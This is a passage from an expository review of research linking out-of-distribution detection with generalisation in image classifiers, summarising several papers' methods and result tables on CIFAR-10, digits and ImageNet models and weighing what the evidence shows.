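In *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization*, Wang and Li link altered pictures in the same way as Shen and colleagues, and also link labelled pictures of the same class. Their detector flags inputs whose features are far from those of the source.

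In their example, the source contains labelled sketches of angels and tigers, and the unlabelled pictures include paintings of both and a panda. Let α be the probability that an alteration makes a picture look like the same subject in the other style, and β the probability that it makes an angel look like a tiger, or the reverse, in the same style. With three features and their chosen weights, the classifier gets every painting right if:

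(9/8) × α > β

Without the labels on the sketches, the condition would be α > β, so the labels help a little. If β is larger than (9/8) × α, both paintings get the same features, and no classifier using them can tell the angel from the tiger. The panda gets its own feature in either case, so detecting pandas is not evidence that the model can classify the paintings.

Wang and Li tested the methods with a mixture of 40% ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, 50% noisy ones and 10% pictures from a different dataset. The table shows accuracy on noisy pictures and FPR95 for two choices of that dataset:

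| Method | Accuracy, house numbers in mixture | FPR95, house numbers | Accuracy, textures in mixture | FPR95, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, maximum softmax probability | 75.1% | 48.5% | 75.1% | 59.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 37.6% | 0.8% | 44.7% | 29.4% |
| WOODS | 52.8% | 2.1% | 83.1% | 39.1% |
| SCONE | 84.7% | 10.9% | 85.6% | 37.2% |
| Wang and Li's method | 86.6% | 0.1% | 81.4% | 12.1% |

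When the pictures to be detected were house numbers, SCONE was far more accurate than WOODS on noisy pictures but worse at detection, and Wang and Li's method was the best of the three at both. When they were textures, Wang and Li's method detected them much better than SCONE but was 4 percentage points less accurate on noisy pictures. It was also slightly less accurate on clean pictures than ordinary training (93.1% with house numbers and 92.5% with textures, compared with 94.8%).

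These results show that one network can improve at both tasks under favourable conditions. The mixture contained the same kind of noise and the same unfamiliar dataset the researchers used for testing, so both were known in advance. Noise also leaves most of each picture intact, so a noisy picture of a cat plausibly stays closer to clean pictures of cats than to anything else.

That assumption could fail under a larger shift. If a group of unlabelled pictures lies far from every source class, we can't tell from the pictures alone whether it is a new class or a familiar one under unusual conditions. If the features are based on background, a margin around the camels would reinforce the misclassification of a cow on sand as a camel.

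### Generalising on the training task

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection through the Lens of Model Generalization*, Garg and Wang (2026) present evidence that detection and generalisation improve together, but they mean generalisation to new source inputs. Their method learns features from unlabelled source pictures, groups the pictures into clusters, and trains a classifier to predict each picture's cluster. The detector flags pictures that produce weak activations in this classifier.

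In a preliminary experiment, they trained on handwritten digits with three kinds of label and tested detection on pictures of clothing:

| Training labels | Accuracy on held-out digits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7% | 0.843 |
| Clusters of raw images | 94.2% | 0.932 |
| True digits | 99.5% | 0.974 |

Accuracy and detection rise together in these three results, but three results are little evidence for a general rule. The network trained on random labels could not generalise at all, yet its detection AUROC was well above 0.5.

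Garg and Wang also use the gap between training and test accuracy to guide their choice of the number of clusters. On CIFAR-10, the gap was smallest with 20 clusters, which also gave the best AUROC, 0.954. On CIFAR-100, raising the number of clusters from 10 to 200 increased AUROC from 0.745 to 0.862, while test accuracy fell from 88.7% to 79.0%. The two accuracies are not comparable, because predicting one of 200 clusters is harder than predicting one of 10. Garg and Wang acknowledge that the gap alone cannot identify the best number of clusters.

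Even a perfect score on held-out source pictures would not show that the classifier generalises out of distribution. In the cow and camel data, for example, a classifier could score perfectly by recognising only grass and sand.

The link between source accuracy and detection also weakens among more accurate classifiers. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in different ways. Among networks less accurate than the standard version (76.2%), higher accuracy went with better detection (rank correlation 0.38). Among those at least as accurate, the correlation was −0.08, too weak to show that detection gets much worse on average as accuracy rises.

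Detectors varied widely around this average, with some getting clearly worse as accuracy rose and others barely changing. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the losses to training techniques such as blending pictures, which improve accuracy but narrow the range of the network's largest logits and make the logits for familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more. A developer who adopts a more accurate version of a classifier therefore needs to retest its detector.
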